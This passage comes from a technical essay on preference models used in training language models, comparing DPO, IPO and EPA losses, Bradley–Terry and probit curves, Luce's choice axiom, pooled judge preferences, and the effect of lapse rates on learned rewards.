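A larger β restrains DPO at 90% or 99%, but nothing restrains it at 100%.

The IPO loss for a pair is the squared distance between a log-ratio and a fixed target:

loss = ( log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] − 1/(2β) )².

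With β at 0.5 the target is 1, so the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the chosen response's odds by 2.72. If labels on a pair disagree, the targets have opposite signs and the best value lies between them. IPO doesn't assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, and it can handle preferences that form a cycle, because each response still has an average chance of winning. But it keeps the formula for π*, so *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) treats IPO as the usual KL-penalized objective with a different reward.

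Azar and colleagues' evidence comes from problems with three or four possible responses. In one, the data contain a single comparison of each pair, and A beats both B and C. DPO trained the policy to write only A at every value of β they tried, while IPO kept it near the reference policy when β was large. In a test with four responses, they report that DPO favoured a response that beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to each of the other two 75% of the time, over a response that beats every rival 75% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because, if all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, so the optimum of the loss favours the second response. The result could instead come from uneven sampling or unfinished training.

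As with reward models, neither the probit curve nor the lapse rate removes the problem that arises when one response is preferred 100% of the time. A variant called cDPO removes it by treating each label as slightly uncertain, much like the remedy Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed for reward models.

The logistic curve has a related weakness when preferences are strong but not unanimous. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two models that both assign a 2% probability to preferring C to B. The first assigns 99.99% to preferring A to C, and the second assigns 98.01%. Because odds multiply, the first model predicts that judges prefer A to B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50.1%. DPO's optimal policy then raises the odds of preferring A to B to the power 1/β.

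Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the problem, and suggest that ordinary reward models are less affected because regularization keeps their scores finite. Tang and colleagues, who include six of IPO's seven authors, later wrote that preferences in practice are almost never deterministic and that losses like DPO's behave reasonably well in that case. Their summarization experiments support this, since DPO matched IPO once they had tuned β.

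IPO also has drawbacks. Its target doesn't depend on how strongly the reference policy favours the rejected response. If the reference policy writes that response five times as often as the chosen one and β is 0.5, a policy with zero IPO loss still writes it 1.8 times as often, a problem that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) analyses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between two responses. A policy that cut the probabilities of A and B from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.002 and 0.001 would have the same loss as the reference policy, despite having moved far from it.

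### Responses that nobody compared

This freedom is the basis of a second criticism. Hong, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (2024, ICML 2025) that the DPO loss can have many minimizers, only one of which is the optimal policy. The Bradley–Terry likelihood has a unique maximum only if the comparisons link all the items, but a language model can write an unlimited number of responses that no judge has seen.

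In the earlier example, all responses other than A and B, grouped as C, have a total probability of 0.7 under the reference policy. If the data compare only A and B, minimizing the loss fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's at 14.8 but does not constrain C's probability. The optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.649, 0.044 and 0.307, but a policy that gives them 0.065, 0.004 and 0.931 has the same loss.

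In practice, the minimizer that training reaches depends partly on the starting point. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number for each of A, B and C. Gradient descent from the reference policy raises A's number, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves C's unchanged. It ends at probabilities of 0.425, 0.029 and 0.547, which would be the optimal policy if C's reward were halfway between those of A and B. That assumption is wrong here because C is no better than B, though it would be a reasonable guess without information about C. In a real language model, shared weights also affect the probabilities of unseen responses, which can make the policy better or worse.

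Hong and colleagues checked how DPO treats answers to a different prompt, which judges would almost never prefer. After training, β log(π/π_ref) was not substantially lower for these answers than for the rejected responses, although the true reward of these answers should be far lower.

They propose a model of a judge who picks the best of all possible responses, with probability exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all of them. Under mild assumptions, its likelihood has a unique maximum, which is the optimal policy. Because nobody can compute the sum, their training loss, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), uses a sample. It compares the chosen response with the rejected one and with responses to other prompts in the same batch:

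loss = −log( exp(r_chosen) / [exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected) + Σ exp(r_mismatched)] ),

where r is β log(π/π_ref). This is the K-way softmax that Ziegler and colleagues used for choices among four, except that no judge has seen the mismatched responses. Without them it reduces to the DPO loss. Z cancels here too, because all the scores in the formula belong to the same prompt.

The criticism applies to pairwise losses in general. Azar and colleagues show that IPO also has infinitely many minimizers if some responses the policy can produce never appear in the data, and a probit version of DPO would have the same problem. Hong and colleagues consider the Bradley–Terry model adequate for training ordinary reward models and attribute the flaw to DPO, where the reward comes from the policy itself.

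They report that EPA consistently beat DPO on open benchmarks. The theorem about a unique maximum doesn't fully explain this result, because EPA only approximates the ideal model. The approximation becomes exact only with very many rejected responses, and it treats each chosen response as if it were the best possible one. EPA also trains on answers to other prompts as examples of bad answers, which DPO doesn't do, and this extra information could account for some or all of the improvement.

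## Do people choose the way the model assumes?

The Bradley–Terry formula has theoretical support as a model of human choice. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice, and it also follows if judges perceive the value of each response with a particular kind of random error. The evidence from real judges is mixed. They agree more often when two responses differ more in quality, and in one large dataset the logistic curve predicted their choices closely. The evidence fits much less well with the assumption that one score per response can represent every judge's preferences.

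### Luce's choice axiom

Under Luce's axiom, the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, as long as a person never rules out an option entirely. Suppose judges who see A, B and C together pick them 9, 3 and 1 times in 13. The odds of A against B are 3 to 1, so under the axiom judges who see only A and B must pick A 75% of the time. Since the odds for every pair come from the same three shares, the odds of A against C, 9 to 1, equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C, each 3 to 1. Good started from this multiplication property in 1955.

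The general formula takes one more step. Take any option k as a reference and let v(i) be the odds of i against k. Within any set of options, the probabilities are in proportion to the v values and add up to 1, so

P(i) = v(i) / (sum of v over all the options).

Writing v(i) as exp(r_i) turns this into the softmax, which with two options is the Bradley–Terry formula. Robotics took its standard model of human behaviour from the same axiom, as Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) recount in *LESS is More*.

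The axiom includes no assumption about noise or the shape of the link function, yet it implies that the link function must be logistic. But it is a claim about how people choose, and it is doubtful when some options resemble each other. Even a judge whose choices between pairs all follow the Bradley–Terry formula could break the axiom when choosing among three options.

### Random error in perceived values

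The other derivation starts from Thurstone's model, in which a judge perceives response i as having the value r_i + e_i, where e_i is a random error, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. Thurstone assumed normal errors. Independent errors from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that an error is below t is exp(−exp(−t)), give the logistic curve instead.

To see why, write p_A = exp(r_A) and p_B = exp(r_B), the worths of the 1952 formula.

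1. The probability that B's perceived value is below some number u is exp(−p_B e^(−u)).
2. The probability density of A's perceived value at u is p_A e^(−u) exp(−p_A e^(−u)).
3. A wins if its perceived value is u and B's is below u. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all u gives ∫ p_A e^(−u) exp(−(p_A + p_B) e^(−u)) du.
4. Substituting w = e^(−u) turns this into ∫ p_A exp(−(p_A + p_B) w) dw, from 0 to infinity, which equals p_A / (p_A + p_B).

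With more options, the exponent contains more worths and the result is the K-way softmax.

Assuming only that the difference between two errors is logistic would be simpler than giving each response its own Gumbel error, but Sun and colleagues point out a problem. The error difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic. With a Gumbel error for each response, the two differences share B's error, so they aren't independent and their sum can still be logistic.

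The assumption of Gumbel errors is the weak point. The Gumbel distribution is lopsided, with a long tail towards high values, and statisticians mostly use it for the largest of many random quantities, such as the highest flood in a year. It's hard to see why a judge's error about a summary should have that shape. Thurstone's normal errors are at least as natural, and they give the probit model.

### Boltzmann-rational people

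In robotics and AI, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(b × reward). The coefficient b measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At b = 0 the choice is random, and as b grows the person almost always picks the best. (Most papers write this coefficient as β, the letter used above for the weight of the KL penalty.)

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this model to interpret many kinds of feedback in the same way. The method needs the set of options the person could have chosen and a way to translate each option into robot behaviour. For a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. For a demonstration, they are all the paths the person could have demonstrated. For switching a robot off, they are pressing the button and doing nothing, so pressing it counts as preferring a path that stops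 at that moment to the path the robot would have completed. Each choice gives a likelihood for the same reward function, so a robot can combine them into one estimate.

The softmax's versatility is a strong practical argument for using it, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. Jeon and colleagues also warn that when the options are implicit, the modeller may guess them wrongly and learn a worse reward.

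They offer a separate reason to believe the formula. If a person settles for good enough, the average reward of their choices falls short of the best available by some tolerance ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula is the one with the highest entropy. It spreads the choices as widely as the tolerance allows and so assumes nothing else about the person.

The argument works for a single set of options, but the Bradley–Terry model also needs b to be the same for every pair, and with a fixed tolerance ε, b changes with the gap Δ between the two options. The average shortfall for a pair is Δ times the probability of picking the worse option, so that probability is ε/Δ. If ε is 0.27, a person picks the worse option 27% of the time at a gap of 1, just as under Bradley–Terry with b = 1. At a gap of 3, the person picks it 9% of the time instead of 4.7%, and at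 a gap of 10, 2.7% of the time instead of 0.005%. To match these rates, b would have to fall to 0.77 at a gap of 3 and 0.36 at a gap of 10.

### What does a 73% chance mean?

A model that gives A a 73% chance of being chosen over B can be right for several reasons. A single judge might be inconsistent and pick A 73% of the time. Judges might disagree, with 73% always picking A and the rest always picking B. Or the choice might depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as which instructions the judge had, and the circumstances that favour A might hold in 73% of cases.

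Sun and colleagues describe the assumptions behind reward modelling in terms of judges who differ. Each response has a fixed score, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the judge's choice is then certain. They note that the Bradley–Terry formula also follows if the scores are certain and the comparison is random. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is, what day it is or which goal the judge had in mind.

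With one label per pair, a single judge who wavers and a group of judges who disagree produce the same data, but the score means something different in each case. For the single judge, it estimates what that judge values once the slips average out. For the group, it summarizes the population's preferences and may not match any one judge's.

Researchers can separate the explanations by asking again. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Gooding and Mansoor looked at the comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues and reported that the researchers on that project reached about 95% agreement after discussing them. This suggests that much of their initial disagreement came from things one of them had missed rather than from fixed differences in taste, though discussion also puts pressure on people to conform.

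### Do judges agree more when the gap is wider?

Under any increasing link function, agreement should rise with the reward gap, and it does in the summarization data. Before any discussion, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries sampled from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest, which were between a weaker model's summary and one written by a person. Agreement varied more across individual pairs. On one pair, 22 labelers split 11 to 11, and on another, all 22 chose the same summary, which under Bradley–Terry is compatible with any gap above about 1.9.

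InstructGPT's figures left open whether most pairs have a majority view or are a mixture of obvious cases and pairs on which labelers split evenly. Gooding and Mansoor also report that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement from 72% to 77%. A majority vote can't raise agreement on evenly split pairs, so at least some of the contested pairs have a real majority behind one response. If every pair were equally contested, a fourth judge would match the majority of three about 78% of the time.

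Gooding and Mansoor then trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for high agreement, for low agreement, for a spread of agreement levels, or at random. The spread gave the most accurate model, and low agreement gave clearly the worst. They also compared the models' scores, after the same amount of training, with expert ratings of news summaries. The high-agreement model's scores correlated best with the ratings of factual consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.22 for the spread model. The spread model's scores correlated best with the ratings of relevance, at 0.69 against 0.46 for the high-agreement model.

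These results are slight evidence against a single scale of quality. If summaries differed only in how good they were, choosing pairs by agreement should affect how much a model learns from the labels, but not which aspects of quality the scores reflect. But the datasets were small, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Do score gaps predict choices?

A stricter test compares the predicted share of judges who prefer a response with the actual share. Bai, Jones and colleagues ran it on Anthropic's preference models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). On comparisons held back from training, they checked how often crowd workers had chosen the higher-scoring response at each score gap Δ. If the model is calibrated, that frequency is σ(Δ).

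A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very closely. One trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident, so workers chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than it predicted. These results are the most direct evidence that the curve describes labelers' choices of text.

The calibration evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of how Bai and colleagues prepared the data. Workers marked how strongly they preferred one response, and the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest mark, so the Bradley–Terry curve matched a set of choices that left out the most hesitant ones. Training also pushes a network towards calibration, since the loss is lowest when predicted and actual shares match. A network trained with the normal curve instead might pass the same test against its own predictions.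 And because calibration is an average over many pairs and judges, it can be perfect while the scores misrepresent every individual judge.

Calibration also got worse at high scores, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward high scores. To study this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained language models to score well on the first. The two preference models agreed early in training. Later the second gave lower scores, so part of the apparent improvement came from errors peculiar to the first. When crowd workers compared language models from different stages of training, their preferences didn't match the predicted win rates either. Bai and colleagues blame the shortage of high-scoring responses in the data.

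*CHARM* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for whole language models. It uses reward-model scores to predict how often one model's responses should beat another's, then compares those predictions with win rates based on people's votes on the site Chatbot Arena. The reward models overvalued some language models' responses, and adjusting the scores reduced the mismatch. The Arena win rates are calculated from Elo ratings with the logistic formula, so both sides of the comparison assume the Bradley–Terry curve. The mismatch can therefore show that the scores are wrong, but it can't test the curve itself.

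In the failures at high scores and in the Arena comparison, the networks had learned inaccurate scores for unfamiliar text. This could happen even if judges followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so these failures aren't evidence against any of the three assumptions.

### Options that resemble each other

Bobu and colleagues tested Luce's axiom by asking people to choose a path across a grid. In one version, participants saw two equally short paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, and a bad path through the obstacle as an attention check. Of these participants, 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 saw the same paths plus two more, equally short, on the right.

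Under Luce's axiom, each new path should take the same proportion of choices from all the others, so only 23% should have gone left, but 41% did, about 15 people instead of 9. The difference is statistically significant, though the study is small. People seem to have treated the three paths on the right almost as a single option.

Bobu and colleagues propose a correction called LESS, which divides each option's weight exp(r) by a measure of how many similar options surround it. LESS predicted that 47.5% would go left, as before, which is consistent with the data. Neither model fit the data perfectly, because people also favoured one of the three paths on the right.

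The result counts against the K-way softmax, and therefore against Ziegler and colleagues' model of four-way choices and the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. It doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs. With only two options, similarity is the same in both directions, so the LESS correction cancels and leaves the usual formula.

Similarity could still affect choices in another way, by making small differences in quality easier to notice. Suppose that response A+ is response A with one factual error corrected, and that B is a quite different response that judges like as much as A. Almost everyone who sees A and A+ side by side will notice the correction, so perhaps 95% prefer A+. Judges who see A+ and B may still be nearly split, because one small correction rarely outweighs a difference in style. But if A and B have equal scores, A+ leads both by the same gap, so a model that predicts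 95% for the first pair must also predict 95% for the second. Changing the link function can't fix this, because the prediction would still depend only on the gap. The example is hypothetical, and data that compare each response only once can't show how common such cases are.

### Judges who disagree

Pooling the choices of people with different tastes causes some of the clearest problems. Suppose that every judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, but 60% of them score A 2 points above B and the other 40% score it 6 points below. The first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second 0.2%, so A wins 52.9% of all comparisons. The best-fitting score gap is log(0.529/0.471), or +0.12, while the average of the judges' gaps is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6, or −1.2. The reward model therefore prefers A, although the judges' average score favours B.

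| Gap for the 40% minority | Share of choices for A | Fitted gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 57.6% | +0.31 | +0.4 |
| −6 | 52.9% | +0.12 | −1.2 |
| −60 | 52.8% | +0.11 | −22.8 |

Once the minority's preference is strong, making it stronger hardly affects the result. A judge with a gap of −6 already picks B almost every time, so widening the gap to −60 makes little difference. The fitted gap is also perfectly calibrated, since it predicts exactly the observed 52.9%.

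Whether +0.12 is a mistake depends on what a gap measures. A gap inferred from choices measures how reliably a person picks one response over the other, which can be high even when the person cares little about the difference. If gaps measured how much people care, the reward model would be failing to account for serious objections. Averaging gaps across people also assumes that one person's point is worth the same as another's, which comparisons can't establish.

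Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the strength of people's preferences matters. A company trains a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions, and asks its customers which responses they prefer. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps most users a little and greatly harms the few who need the grant to afford college.

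They prove that in such cases a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs and scores free to take any value. Borda count is a voting rule that here amounts to each response's average chance of being preferred to the others. Fitting numerical ratings by squared error would instead recover each response's average rating.

The Borda count can rank a response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose that 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% of judges prefer it to A, although only 40% do. Without the comparisons involving C, A would have come first. The ranking of two responses thus depends on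 which other responses the developers included.

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, and it has axioms for judging the rules that do this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents a theorem about two of these axioms, published by Ge and colleagues in 2024. Pairwise majority consistency requires that, if the majority's choices on every pair form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. The example above breaks this axiom, because the majority ranks A, B, C and the rule returns a different order. Pareto optimality is weaker, requiring only that if every judge prefers one response to another, the rule ranks that response higher.

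Ge and colleagues consider rewards that are weighted sums of features and show that Bradley–Terry fitting can break both axioms. In their proof, two groups of judges disagree about most responses, but every judge prefers c′ to the almost identical c. The same weights must fit all the pairs, and the weights that best fit the disputed pairs score c slightly above c′. This depends on the limited number of weights. If every response could have its own score, as in the Borda theorem, a response that every judge preferred to another would always score higher.

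The theorem covers nearly every convex loss on the gap, including the probit and margin losses. The problem with pooling therefore lies in the assumption of a single score, and changing the curve wouldn't help. Rawat also reports a 2025 result by Gölz and colleagues that fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to users with different preferences unavoidably loses some welfare.

The pooling also gives judges a reason to misreport. A judge who wants A to beat B can lower B's average by choosing against B in comparisons that don't include A. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

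Real datasets contain such hidden context. In Anthropic's public data, workers judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and the labels don't show which goal applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. These models detected the conflict between the two goals without labels identifying them. Penalizing responses with uncertain scores then greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred a jailbroken response, one produced by a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

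### Circular preferences

A person's preferences are circular if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Giving each response a single score cannot represent such preferences, whatever the link function. Pooled preferences can be circular even when each judge is consistent. If a third of judges rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. As with the circular choices between Hopper clips, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score.

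Individuals can also have circular preferences. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed this in 1969 with a series of gambles in which each slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some people chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances looked about the same, but chose the better chance when comparing the two ends of the series, where the difference was obvious. Tversky had selected participants who seemed prone to this, so his study shows that circular preferences occur but not how common they are. As in Tversky's gambles, the written instructions for judging Hopper clips used a second criterion when the clips were about equal on the first.

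There is much less evidence about circular preferences in judgements of text, partly because most datasets have no sets of three responses in which to look for them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked responses, and a ranking can't contain a circle, even if the same labeler would have produced one when judging the pairs separately. Researchers have developed training methods that allow for circular preferences, but this doesn't show that labelers often have them.

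### What the wrong model does to the reward

With simulated judges, the researcher knows the true reward and can therefore measure the damage. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a set of simulated judges for the kind of training that Christiano and colleagues introduced. Each judge compares two clips of a simulated robot and has at most one fault.

| Simulated judge | How it answers | What it breaks in the Bradley–Terry model |
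|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward | Nothing, as it is the limit of very large b |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula with b = 1 | Nothing |
| Mistake | Picks the clip with more reward, then reverses the answer 10% of the time | The logistic link |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close | The logistic link |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have little reward | Only the gap counts |
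| Myopic | Gives less weight to earlier steps of the clip | The added assumption that timing within a clip doesn't matter |

Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip judges and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. Stoc follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the learner had the right model of that judge, and the noise itself caused much of the poor performance. On the four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip judges were more useful than the Oracle, although, unlike the Oracle, they break the model.

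Bobu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how assuming the wrong model affects inference. They simulated people who chose paths by either the Boltzmann formula or LESS, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each kind of person, then inferred their preferences under both assumptions. The inference was significantly more accurate when the assumption matched the person. When people followed LESS but the learner assumed the Boltzmann formula, it learned too little from paths that resembled many others and too much from unusual ones.

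Assuming that people are more reliable than they are can be especially harmful. Suppose a robot is deciding whether A or B is better by 1 point, and the judge's true b is 1, so the judge picks the worse option 27% of the time. If the robot assumes the right b, one wrong answer makes the wrong conclusion 2.7 times as likely as the right one. If it assumes b is 5, the same answer makes the wrong conclusion 148 times as likely. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concludes that overestimating b is especially harmful and that learning b from the data avoids the problem.

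The best defence of the simple model comes from the same paper, which finds that a Boltzmann formula with a learned b can approximate many known systematic biases in human choice well enough to improve the inferred reward. A reward model trained on one kind of comparison learns b automatically, because doubling all its scores has the same effect as doubling b. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody chooses exactly as the formula says. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so it doesn't need the exact curve.

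The defence is convincing for faults in the curve. Suppose half the judges have b = 2 and half have b = 0.5, but all share the same scores. They pick the better response 75% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% of the time at a gap of 4. A logistic curve fitted to the first figure predicts 98.8% for the second, so it understates how often judges pick the worse of two very different responses. But the better response still wins more often at every gap, and the fitted scores put each pair in the right order. The size of the gap is still wrong, which matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Even a perfect model of choice wouldn't settle how large the gap in reward should be. Bai and colleagues admit they have no good reason for using the preference score directly as the reward, and suspect that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might work better.

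The defence fails when judges want different things, because they then disagree about the order itself. In the example with the 60% and 40% groups, changing b rescales the fitted gap of +0.12 but cannot make it negative.

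## Would a probit have learned a different reward?

A developer who trained with the normal curve instead of the logistic one would probably get almost the same reward model, as long as the labels were clean. Once their scales match, the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point. But when one response is far better than the other, a probit model reacts more strongly to labels that contradict its scores. No published experiment appears to compare the two curves on people's choices between language-model responses with everything else held equal. The evidence comes from mathematics, older experiments on other kinds of judgement, and newer reward models that change more than the curve.

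### Thurstone's model

In Thurstone's 1927 model, the judge's sensation of each response is its score plus a normal error with standard deviation s, and the judge picks the response with the stronger sensation. The difference between two independent errors of this kind is normal with standard deviation √2 s, which gives the formula that Chu and Ghahramani used:

P(A beats B) = Φ(Δ / (√2 s)).

The errors don't have to be independent. A judge in a bad mood may mark both responses down, but the shared error cancels in the difference. If the errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) s, which changes only the scale. We can't estimate s from comparisons, because doubling s and every score leaves all the probabilities the same. Setting the standard deviation of the difference to 1 gives P = Φ(Δ) and the loss −log Φ(Δ).

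Thurstone treated the normal curve as provisional. *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) quotes his suggestion that researchers try triangular and other error distributions to see which leaves the smallest discrepancies. Thurstone kept the normal because its scale values agreed closely with the data. The Gumbel distribution, which leads to the Bradley–Terry formula, only became prominent in statistics in 1928, the year after he published his theory.

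The choice between the probit and Bradley–Terry also has a psychological interpretation. If a sensation adds up many small independent signals, its errors are roughly normal, as the probit assumes, but if it depends only on the strongest of many signals, they are roughly Gumbel, which leads to Bradley–Terry. Either could describe someone reading a summary, who might weigh everything in it or react to one glaring mistake.

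### How close are the two curves?

At a reward gap of 1, σ(Δ) gives 73.1% and Φ(Δ) gives 84.1%, but most of this difference is one of scale. Dividing the gap by 1.702 before applying Φ brings the two curves as close together as possible. A network trained with −log Φ(Δ) therefore learns gaps about 1.7 times smaller than one trained with −log σ(Δ). If the developer kept the same β for reinforcement learning, the KL penalty would be about 1.7 times as strong relative to the reward.

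| Reward gap | Judges pick the worse response, Bradley–Terry | Judges pick the worse response, probit with Φ(Δ/1.702) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 470 million |

The logistic and probit curves fit judgements of a single pair equally well, because either can match any share of judges with a suitable gap in reward. They differ in the rule for predicting A against C from the results for A against B and B against C. Yellott proves that two models of Thurstone's type can differ in their predictions about pairs only through this rule.

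The table applies this rule to several curves, assuming judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time.

| Curve | Account of the judge | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Dawkins's threshold model (1969) | 87.5% |
| Logistic with a 10% lapse rate | Gumbel errors, plus answers at random | 88.2% |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Gumbel errors | 90.0% |
| Gamma, r = 2 | A race to two points | 90.5% |
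| Normal (probit) | Normal errors | 91.1% |

In Dawkins's model, each option has a threshold, which is lower for better-liked options, and the judge's level of excitation fluctuates. If the level passes only one option's threshold, the judge chooses that option. If it passes both, the judge guesses, and if it passes neither, the judge waits. Dawkins collected a good deal of data on paired choices. According to Yellott, Dawkins's model, Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model all fitted the data very well and made nearly identical predictions.

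Stern's *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (1990) treats a comparison as a race. Two sides score points at random, each at its own rate, and the first to reach r points wins. The time a side needs to reach r points follows a gamma distribution. A race to one point gives the Bradley–Terry model, and as r grows the model approaches Thurstone's, so both belong to one family.

Two years later, Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) asked whether data can separate such models. "Linear" means that the probability of a preference depends only on the gap between two scores. Hamilton and colleagues cite this paper, along with earlier work by Chambers and Cox, when they write that the fitted logistic and probit models are usually very similar in practice.

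To distinguish 90.0% from 91.1% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a researcher needs about 5,300 judgements of the pair A and C, even if she knows both 75% figures exactly. If she has to estimate those too, she needs nearly 11,000 judgements of each of the three pairs. The total is about half the number of judgements in the whole summarization dataset of 2020.

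It takes fewer judgements to tell the two models apart when preferences are more lopsided. If judges prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time each, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will prefer A to C 98.8% of the time and probit predicts 99.5%. About 1,500 judgements of A against C are enough to distinguish these predictions. But random answers can hide a difference this small. Judges who follow the probit model but answer at random 1.6% of the time would also prefer A to C 98.8% of the time, and Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of random answers six times as high.

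### What choices can reveal about the errors

If a researcher collected enough data and the normal curve fitted perfectly, she could conclude that the judges' errors were normal, provided that the errors were independent and had the same distribution for every response. Yellott derives this from a theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936. A perfect logistic fit would not show that the errors were Gumbel, because other distributions also produce a logistic curve, though they are so contrived that Yellott doubts anyone would build a theory of choice on them. If errors can be correlated, no amount of choice data identifies their distribution.

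If errors are independent, choices among three options satisfy Luce's axiom only when the errors are Gumbel. Yellott also conjectured that three-way choices would distinguish any two error distributions of different types, but he gave a counterexample in a later note. The counterexample doesn't affect his results for the normal and Gumbel distributions.

His most intuitive argument for the Gumbel is that duplicating every option equally shouldn't change what people choose. Someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should be just as likely to choose coffee when the tray holds two identical cups of each drink as when it holds one. Among models with independent errors, only the Gumbel guarantees this for any number of copies. With normal errors, judges who prefer A to B 75% of the time would choose a copy of A about 79% of the time when shown two copies of each.

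This is an argument for the softmax when judges choose among several responses, as Ziegler's labelers did. It applies only when every option has the same number of copies. Copying A alone causes the problem that Bobu and colleagues found with similar paths. The argument also doesn't help with choosing a curve for pairs, which nearly all reward models train on.

### Mislabeled pairs

At matched scale, the slope of the probit loss is

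−φ(Δ/1.702) / (1.702 × Φ(Δ/1.702)),

where φ is the bell-shaped normal density. The table shows the size of this slope when a label contradicts the scores, so that the response the judge chose has the lower one.

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Bradley–Terry | Probit | Bradley–Terry with a 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 1.90 | 0.11 |
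| −10 | 1.00 | 3.55 | 0.001 |

At a score gap of −5, a contradictory label pulls on the scores almost twice as hard under probit as under Bradley–Terry, and at −10 it pulls three and a half times as hard. The stronger pull helps correct the scores if the network is wrong, but it makes them worse if the judge pressed the wrong key.

For example, suppose that judges care only about factual errors, and that each error lowers a response's score by exactly 1 point. The judges follow Bradley–Terry except on 6% of comparisons, where they answer at random. One response has one more error than the other in half the pairs, and five more in the other half. With unlimited data, the models estimate the penalty per error as follows, with the probit figures on the matched scale.

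| Model | Estimated cost of one error (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Probit | 0.66 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.72 |
| Bradley–Terry with a 6% lapse rate | 1.00 |
| Probit with a 6% lapse rate | 1.04 |
| Bradley–Terry with a 10% lapse rate | 1.10 |

Without a lapse rate to account for slips, both models fit a smaller penalty per error, because judges sometimes pick a response with five more errors. The probit model shrinks the penalty more, but the difference between the two models is small compared with the effect of omitting the lapse rate. Even a lapse rate that is too high works better than none. So dropping the 2017 lapse rate, which language-model researchers did without comment, probably changed their rewards more than choosing the logistic curve did.

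In this example a developer could undo the error by lowering β, because the error shrinks every reward gap by the same proportion. Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be so uniform. If labelers mostly misjudge long technical answers, the gaps between good and bad technical answers shrink more than the others, and no single value of β corrects them all.

### Would the ranking change?

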